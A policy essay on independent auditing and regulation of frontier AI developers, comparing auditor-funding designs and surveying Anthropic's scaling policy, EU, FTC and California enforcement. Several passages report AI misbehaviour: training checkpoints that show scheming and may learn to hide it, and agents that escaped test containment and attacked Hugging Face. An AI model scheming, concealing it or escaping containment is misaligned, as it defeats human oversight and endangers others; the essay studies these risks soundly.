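Other defenders argue that legislators should leave the methods open. Fathom's chief executive says AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. He has a point, because if Illinois had written a test into its act in 2026, that test could easily be useless by the first audit in 2028. But a legislature can leave the choice of test open and still require every auditor to publish the test it used, the passing score and what it couldn't examine. Illinois requires a description of the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed, which covers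 part of this.

There are also reasons to expect Illinois to do better than New York City. A developer can't easily decide that the Illinois law doesn't apply to it, because the thresholds are set in computing power and revenue. So few companies exceed them that one official could check all their websites in an afternoon. The Illinois auditor must also state whether the company complied, while a New York auditor can just report a ratio. Illinois will probably get its reports, but they may be as inconsistent and shallow as some of the European ones.

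## Which institutional designs could make auditors independent?

Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat used to. A legislature could have someone else choose the auditor, pay the auditor, or both. It could also change who is told about bad findings, since an honest report does little for the public if only the developer reads it.

The table compares six designs. In the last column, d is the chance that an auditor finds a serious flaw, and r is the chance that people outside the developer hear about it.

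| Design | Who pays? | Who picks the auditor? | Where does a bad finding go? | What does it raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-paid audits with an oversight board | The developer | The developer | The developer's directors, with a shorter version for the public | Mainly r |
| Levy with assigned auditors | All developers, through a fund | The fund | The developer and the fund | Mainly r |
| Licensed verifiers that compete for clients | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The verifier, which can demand repairs | Mainly d |
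| Compulsory liability insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer, which can refuse cover | Mainly d |
| Public inspectors on site | Taxpayers or licence fees | The government | A regulator that can order a halt | Both |
| Mixed system | Public money for critical tests, developers for the rest | The government for critical tests, developers for the rest | A regulator, for critical tests | Both, for critical tests |

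### Developer-paid audits with an oversight board

AI developers could buy safety audits the way companies already buy audits of their accounts. A developer would pick an accredited auditor, pay the fee and receive the full report. An oversight board would inspect a sample of audits and could withdraw accreditation from a careless or dishonest auditor.

Brundage and colleagues want a board for AI modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. The board could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would expose an auditor who had left out a finding, which should raise r, or one who had barely looked, which should raise d a little. To keep the board itself independent, Brundage and colleagues would give seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries and let several governments appoint and remove members.

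They also propose rules on the auditors' own conflicts of interest:

- Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the developer they audit. Other members of the team must disclose any shares they hold.
- People who move between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction, must go through a cooling-off period.
- Audit firms must keep audits strictly separate from consulting, with limits on the other services they sell.
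- No audit firm may depend on one client for a large share of its revenue. Other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions to conflict-of-interest rules because so few people have the right skills. Many of them own shares in private companies that are hard to sell at short notice. If a long cooling-off period excluded too many of them, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under a different lead auditor. An audit firm could abuse this by putting an unconflicted person in charge while a conflicted subcontractor did the actual audit. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would make that riskier, and there is some evidence that signatures have improved financial audits.

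A specialist firm may be unable to meet a 10% limit on revenue from any one developer. If its only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees, each would provide 20% of its revenue. It could take on other clients, but firms with many other clients are more likely to be large consultancies, which have other services to sell to developers. Accenture would easily meet the limit for Anthropic, but its joint business group with Anthropic would probably break a strict rule on other services.

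Even an auditor who obeyed all these rules would want the developer to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues accepted this and called for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't depend on the audited company. The advantage of starting with developer-paid audits is that existing firms could begin work without waiting for a new tax or agency. Brundage has suggested a compromise in which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

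### A levy with assigned auditors

A common fund can stop developers from choosing and directly paying their own auditors. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. A non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the auditors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Auditors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

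An auditor would then have much less to lose by reporting a flaw, because the developer could not switch to a more lenient auditor. That should raise r, as it seems to have done in Gujarat, although the reform there also included random re-checks. The effect on d is less certain. An assigned auditor might need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, so a fund that moved auditors after every audit would waste much of what they had learned.

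Even a small levy would raise a lot of money by the standards of AI evaluation. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, a 0.1% levy would raise $47 million a year from Anthropic alone. METR's operating budget in 2025 was $8.2 million, so the levy could pay for nearly six organisations of that size. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit that Brundage now runs, had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026, according to The Decoder. The UK AI Security Institute is one of the few evaluators with a larger budget, at £66 million a year, and the levy would cover about half of it.

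Anthropic could afford to pay more. It plans to spend about $200 million a year on evaluation with Accenture, which is equivalent to a levy of 0.43%.

A fund would probably run short of people before money. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026. At a similar cost per person, $47 million would employ about 170 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on frontier AI safety at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Levies on three or four developers could therefore pay for more people than these organisations now employ, and the fund would have to train new evaluators or hire them away from the developers.

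The choice of what to tax also matters. A company that trained a dangerous model but had no product to sell would pay nothing under a levy on revenue. It would pay under a levy on capital spending if it bought its own computers, but might not if it rented them.

Developers could still influence a voluntary fund. Tech Policy Press suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, should set it up and provide the initial money. If five companies contributed equally and one left in protest at a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Listed American companies already pay one, based mainly on their market value, to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

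A levy also can't force a developer to give auditors access, so the law would have to require access as well as payment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could refuse to accredit an audit if the developer had withheld important records.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

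*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes splitting AI regulation between governments and private companies. A government would set a goal, such as a low risk that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the developers choosing a regulator.

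Hadfield and Clark describe how licensed auditing could work for biological weapons risks. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company of its choice, which would try to get past the safeguards on the developer's models. A group of experts would license companies whose tests give high confidence that a model won't help non-state groups produce dangerous toxins. The experts would keep checking the companies' work and could suspend or revoke their licences.

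The verifiers would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government held them all to the same safety standard. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investors and engineers, who would invent better ways to test and monitor AI. That would raise d, but it would raise r only if verifiers feared losing their licences more than losing clients.

Legislators have already adopted versions of this idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which developers volunteer for verification because it earns them trust and more legal certainty. The federal FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A Fortune article (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that Boeing alone doesn't decide whether its aircraft are ready to fly. But Hadfield and Clark treat the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what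 happens when a government underfunds its oversight of private checkers.

Certifiers could compete to be the most lenient. The main criticism of these proposals in the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* is that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

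Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat. But they argue that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose cheating. Governments could also revoke regulators' licences. Suppose a regulator would lose $5 million a year by refusing to pass a client, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Honesty would be more profitable only if leniency carried more than a 10% chance of losing the licence each year.

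This reply is more convincing for an industry with 1,000 companies than for frontier AI. If three verifiers checked five developers, the government would have almost as many organisations to watch as if it checked the developers itself. It might also hesitate to revoke one verifier's licence if the other two were too busy to take on the work. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market with many fewer regulators than AI companies, but notes that the numbers depend on whether the market includes only the few companies building general-purpose AI. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers.

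The government also needs a way to tell whether a verifier is doing well. It can count accidents for self-driving cars, but it can't wait for several AI catastrophes to compare verifiers. In the biological weapons example, it would rely on its group of experts to decide what counts as "high confidence". Licensing verifiers reduces the number of experts a government needs, but they would have to be very good.

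### Insurers with their own money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance against harm their models might do. The essay proposes this because an insurer would have to pay for the damage from a dangerous model it had passed, while a verifier might never have to. Before setting a price, the insurer would send its own assessors or hire some to examine the model. If they found a serious flaw, the insurer could charge more, insist on a repair or refuse to insure the model. If the law also banned the release of uninsured models, a refusal would stop the launch.

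The insurer would want its assessors to find flaws, because it would lose money on any they missed, and this should raise d. The insurer would also want them to report those flaws honestly, but only to the insurer. The public might never learn why a developer's premium had doubled, so r would rise only if the law required insurers to disclose refusals to insure and serious findings.

An insurer may also pay for safety work that no single developer would fund. If one owner makes a house more resistant to fire, the neighbours are safer too. The owner gets nothing for protecting them, but a company that insures the whole street benefits, as another essay from the Institute for Law & AI points out. Similarly, a company that insured several developers might pay for a better test of whether models can escape human control, and use it on all the developers' models.

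Insurers don't yet know enough about AI to do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and although insurers learned to price the risk, they didn't learn to verify their customers' security. A law could help by giving insurers a right to inspect, but they would still lack decades of data on accidents that have never happened.

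Insurance works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of its policy. Suppose an audit costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The audit prevents $100 million of expected damage, five times its cost. But an insurer that would pay out at most $1 billion saves only $1 million in expected payouts by ordering it. The insurer would have to cover at least $20 billion of the damage to recoup the cost of the audit.

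AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more cover by selling catastrophe bonds. A separate legal entity would hold investors' money in safe assets while the developer paid them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose that money, which would go towards paying for the damage. Governments could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence, much as they require nuclear plants to have liability cover.

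In the example above, adding $5 billion of bonds to the $1 billion policy would still not make the audit worthwhile. Compulsory insurance would also do little if a developer could buy it from an insurer it owned. Neither bonds nor insurance can deter a developer from risking a catastrophe so severe that nobody would be left to collect.

Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that also helped fund AVERI, as Fortune (2026) reports. Their employer could gain from compulsory insurance, so their caution about the limits of insurance is more believable than praise would be.

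### Public inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at operating power plants, where federal rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular employees. A plant's owner can't choose the inspectors or negotiate what they may look at. The inspectors report problems to the NRC, which can order repairs, fine the owner or shut the plant. The NRC raises most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies can't withhold the fees when they dislike an inspection.

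An inspector working inside an AI developer could watch a model's training instead of testing only the finished product. Apollo Research argues that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and then learn to hide them. MINT Lab reports that Apollo tested saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the system grading it, against its developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Someone who tested only one checkpoint would not know how much the model had changed.

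On-site inspectors should therefore raise both d and r. If an employee without authorisation approaches Apollo's team at OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company, whereas a public inspector could listen to anyone. California's whistleblower law already covers reports to federal authorities, so it might protect an employee who reported a serious danger to a federal inspector. The wider public would hear about the danger only if the regulator also published its findings, as the NRC does with most of its inspection reports.

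Governments may struggle to find enough auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body might need up to a dozen auditors to investigate a single threat from an advanced model. If it needed a separate team of 12 for each of four threats at each of five developers, the total would be 240, which is consistent with their estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff. The same people could earn far more at a developer. Hadfield and Clark also doubt that public employees would have the incentives or support to invent new ways of regulating AI.

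The UK AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff, which is some evidence that a government inspectorate could hire the experts it needs. A government could also set up its inspectorate as a non-profit with legal powers, which would let it pay more than the civil service. Because there are few frontier developers, the inspectorate would have far fewer sites to cover than most inspectorates do.

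Alternatively, a law could require developers to admit private embedded evaluators. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should do this, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Private evaluators would ease the shortage of public staff, but they would have the same old conflict of interest if developers could choose them.

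Inspectors who spend years in one office may also grow too friendly with the people they check. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. An AI inspectorate could set a similar limit, but there are only a handful of developers, so an inspector would soon have worked at all of them.

### Public bodies for the most critical tests

Governments could save their scarce experts for the most important checks. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run tests that both concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and require access to sensitive information, such as a model's internals. Private auditors could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests through a public interface. A public body would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

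Suppose a developer is about to release a model that may help people make weapons. A government team would test it with the safeguards removed and report to a regulator. An accounting firm would check whether managers had followed the company's release policy, and a security company would try to break into the developer's network. The government team wouldn't depend on the developer for future contracts, so both d and r should rise for the weapons test. Unless a common fund paid for the other two checks, they would have the same weaknesses as any developer-paid audit.

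The division of auditing work between government and private firms could change as testing improves. In several industries Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote standard guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. Starting with private firms and moving the work to government later could be harder, because officials would have had little chance to learn how to do it.

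New technology may also let private evaluators do some of the sensitive work. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing system designed to keep AVERI's questions hidden from Google and Google's model hidden from AVERI. A developer that can't see the questions can't train its model to answer them, which should raise d. But MINT Lab reports that some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI accepted, and that Google's services verified part of the system. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI also reported its results to Google in confidence, and the public never saw a score.

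Splitting the work also creates a risk that both auditors miss a problem that spans their areas. The attack on Hugging Face involved both agents that were willing to break the rules and a test environment that failed to contain them. A government team might have judged the agents safe enough, assuming that the containment worked, while a private firm approved the containment, assuming that the agents would not attack it. Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and have access to every specialist's findings. In a mixed system, the lead auditor would need the right to see the government's secret test results, or the government would have to be the lead auditor.

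## Who should set and enforce the rules for AI deployment?

Controlling AI deployment requires setting a standard for how much danger is too much, testing models against it, deciding on release, and punishing developers that breach the standard. An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to decide whether the developer may release it.

When a developer has only its own safety policy to follow, it does all four. Laws give some of the work to other people.

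| Job | Anthropic's own safety policy | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Anthropic's board | The state requires a safety framework, and the developer sets the thresholds in it | EU legislators, with details in a voluntary code |
| Testing | Anthropic's staff, with outside review in some cases | An auditor picked by the developer checks that it followed its framework | The developer and external evaluators, and the EU's AI Office if it chooses |
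| Deciding on release | Anthropic's chief executive and one other senior employee | The developer | The developer, though the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Punishing breaches | Anthropic | The state attorney general, through the courts | The Commission |

### Should one body do all four jobs?

Suppose a developer's own rules forbid it to release any model that helps more than 20% of novices complete a dangerous step in making a weapon, and its new model helps 25%. Because the developer wrote the limit, it can raise the limit to 30%. It can also run the test in different ways until one gives 18%, or grant the model an exception. If anyone complains, the developer can decide that the breach was too small to punish. Any of these choices might be honest, since limits can be too strict and tests can be badly designed.

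The argument against letting one body do all four jobs has three premises. People with a stake in a decision tend to favour themselves, often without noticing. A body that controls all four jobs can make up for an unwelcome result in one by being lenient in another. Outsiders usually can't tell that leniency from an honest change of mind. If all this is true, someone with no stake in the release should do at least one of the jobs.

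The best objection to splitting these four jobs among separate bodies is that some respected regulators do all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes safety rules for nuclear power plants, inspects and licenses the plants, and fines their owners. Its inspectors can tell its rule writers which rules don't work, and after an accident everyone knows whom to blame. With four separate bodies, the testers could blame a badly written limit, and the rule writers could blame the testers for missing the flaw.

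This objection shows that the jobs don't always have to be separate, but it doesn't justify letting a developer do them all. A nuclear regulator earns nothing extra when a plant opens, and the plant's owner can challenge the regulator's decisions in court. Officials may still be reluctant to admit that they approved something dangerous, so there is reason to have someone outside the agency investigate accidents. A developer that judges its own model has the same reluctance, and it also has a financial interest in selling the model.

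### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has had a voluntary public safety policy since September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The original policy said this commitment could require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

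Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then wait until its own protections were as good. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor that can't make that case is close behind.

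Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in a post published the same day. It had expected its models to cross clear danger thresholds, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

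Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but found that American politics had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to provide some of the protections that Anthropic's later models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". It also argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

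These reasons are serious, because if one careful developer stops and three careless ones continue, the public faces much the same danger with less safety research. But Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the first policy that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. It made the promise anyway, and some people relied on it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the LessWrong forum, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he could not free himself later. In fact, Anthropic's board could release the company from its commitments by approving a new version of the policy.

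The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but it doesn't need their consent. Anthropic also required outside review of a risk report only if the report was heavily redacted and covered a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself judges whether a model can do that, so when it disagreed with METR about whether it had reached that point, its answer affected whether it had to accept outside review. It had, however, invited METR in voluntarily.

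A company that can amend its own rules can also tighten them. Anthropic's list of changes shows three more versions by the end of May 2026. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

It used that freedom in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. Both decisions were expensive, and they are evidence that Anthropic didn't drop its promise just to move as fast as possible. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. It had also gone public 11 days before announcing the delay, so it now has public shareholders who may want the next model sooner.

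In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has replaced firm barriers with "reasonable-to-us arguments". Anthropic seems to partly agree, since it writes in the new policy that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a case for their models' safety, and whether the case is good enough.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

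Under the same policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must agree. Anthropic's staff may well know better than anyone how likely Claude is to help someone make a weapon, but that doesn't obviously entitle them to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

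A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 2% chance of killing her, but the patient decides whether to have it. By the same reasoning, AI experts have the authority to estimate how large a risk is but not to decide how much of it the public should bear. The argument assumes that the size of a risk is a factual question that experts can answer better than most people. It also assumes that whether to accept the risk depends on values, about which experts have no special knowledge, and that people who would suffer the harm should have a say.

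Experts might agree that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic that would kill a million people, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. They might also agree that it would save 300 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Releasing it would then save 200 lives a year on average, but someone who understood all these numbers could still object. She might think it worse to risk a million deaths at once, or wrong to endanger people in countries that won't get the new medicines, and training in biology doesn't help much with either question.

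The most serious difficulty is that facts and values are hard to separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, didn't show whether the risk was high or low, so Anthropic had to choose how to treat a model that might be dangerous. It chose to add the safeguards. An equally competent team that cared more about researchers getting answers to harmless questions might have waited for better evidence before adding them. An expert who tells the public only that a model is "safe" has already decided for them how much evidence is enough.

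Experts can leave more of the choice to others by reporting a range of estimates and explaining what would change them. A legislature could then decide who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear. For instance, it could require the developer to show that the risk is below a limit before release, or require a regulator to show that the risk is above the limit before blocking it. This would leave the largest choice to the legislature, though the experts' values would still affect what they choose to measure.

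OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer told New York councillors what level of risk was unacceptable but not how large the risk was. The councillors needed OpenAI's help estimating the risk much more than they needed its help deciding whether to accept it.

### Self-policing, national rules and public participation

The Trump administration has mostly left the rules to the companies. President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence a "constitution" under which companies would police themselves, and said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Companies can change their own rules much faster than Congress can pass a law, and they understand their models better than officials do. But a developer that keeps an expensive promise may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic gave much the same reason for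 dropping its promise to pause, which is evidence against relying on promises alone.

Amodei's position has moved towards compulsory rules. In September 2026 he asked companies to admit embedded evaluators and wanted industry and democratic governments to control the pace of AI together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could improve itself without people, and control the pace of development. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed organisations would do the testing, and that a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

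This proposal would take testing and the final say on release away from developers. Anthropic has reason to like it, because a law would make its rivals take on burdens it already bears. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since the collective-action argument supports a rule that stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is needed. He notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state ones.

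OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI has also argued that releasing AI widely makes it safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist compared this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison also supports outside regulation of AI, because drivers don't write or enforce traffic laws themselves.

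In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A single regulator would be easier to hold responsible than several, though it could end up with all four jobs. Hadfield and Clark propose licensed private verifiers, which would divide the work, but the state would still have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

If experts have no special authority on that question, ordinary people should help answer it. American agencies usually have to publish draft rules and consider the public's comments, but a developer can pay lawyers to write a hundred pages while most citizens never hear that the draft exists. A panel of randomly chosen citizens, like the one Ireland used before its 2018 referendum on abortion, would be harder to dominate. Such a panel could question AI experts over several weekends and then recommend a limit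 on, say, the chance that a model helps cause an epidemic.

Such a panel could set a limit that lasts for years while the tests change, because people's views on how many deaths are worth risking probably change more slowly than AI does. It would be far too slow to judge each new model. A harder problem is that an epidemic would spread to other countries, and a panel of Americans has no better claim than Anthropic to accept that risk for Brazilians. International rules could give other countries a say, but they would take even longer to agree.

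### Who can compel a developer now?

#### The European Commission

In May 2026, the European Commission could test a frontier model only if its developer agreed. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had not agreed to provide its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August. Its AI Office can now demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) says the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The largest fine is usually 3% of a company's annual sales. For Anthropic, that would be $1.4 billion if its sales stayed for a year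 at the $47 billion annual rate it announced in May.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, including how companies used external evaluators. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

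On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission had still learned of some from the press. A duty to report incidents also does little good if the company hasn't noticed them. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

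In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may have trouble proving that the act applies, because the act has exemptions for research and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to sell. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Although the Commission had the legal authority to examine the most advanced models, it told reporters in September that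 it was still building secure facilities to test them.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September. The agency can compel companies to hand over information, and it was preparing compulsory requests, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*. Its investigations can end in civil penalties. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations when the inquiry became public.

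The FTC has no safety standard for frontier models, but it could accuse a developer of misleading customers about its precautions. This gives voluntary safety policies some legal force. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it is harder to accuse of deception.

The inquiry also depends partly on politics. The president chooses the FTC's chairman, and Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" the same month the agency confirmed its investigation.

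#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safety. The case relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance (harm to a whole community).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta had served the company with a subpoena in October. METR could investigate only the questions and dates that OpenAI accepted, but a court can order the company to produce records it would prefer to keep private.

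Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he named. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total for both entities would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every user who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it develops and tests models. An order to change its methods could matter most, but a judge would then have to decide what counts as a safe test environment, a technical question the law doesn't settle.

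OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court had ruled on the claims at the time of the coverage that followed the filing.

California has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This gives state officials a reason to be lenient, which makes the decision to sue more credible. However, Bonta is an elected politician, and suing an unpopular company may win votes.

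A few days before Bonta's lawsuit, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. They argue that the companies can't adequately control the systems they build.

Developers don't need permission from the European Commission, the FTC or California to release a model. All three can act afterwards, but recalling a model can't take back instructions it has already given to someone making a weapon. Amodei has proposed a regulator that could block a release, but Congress would have to create it.
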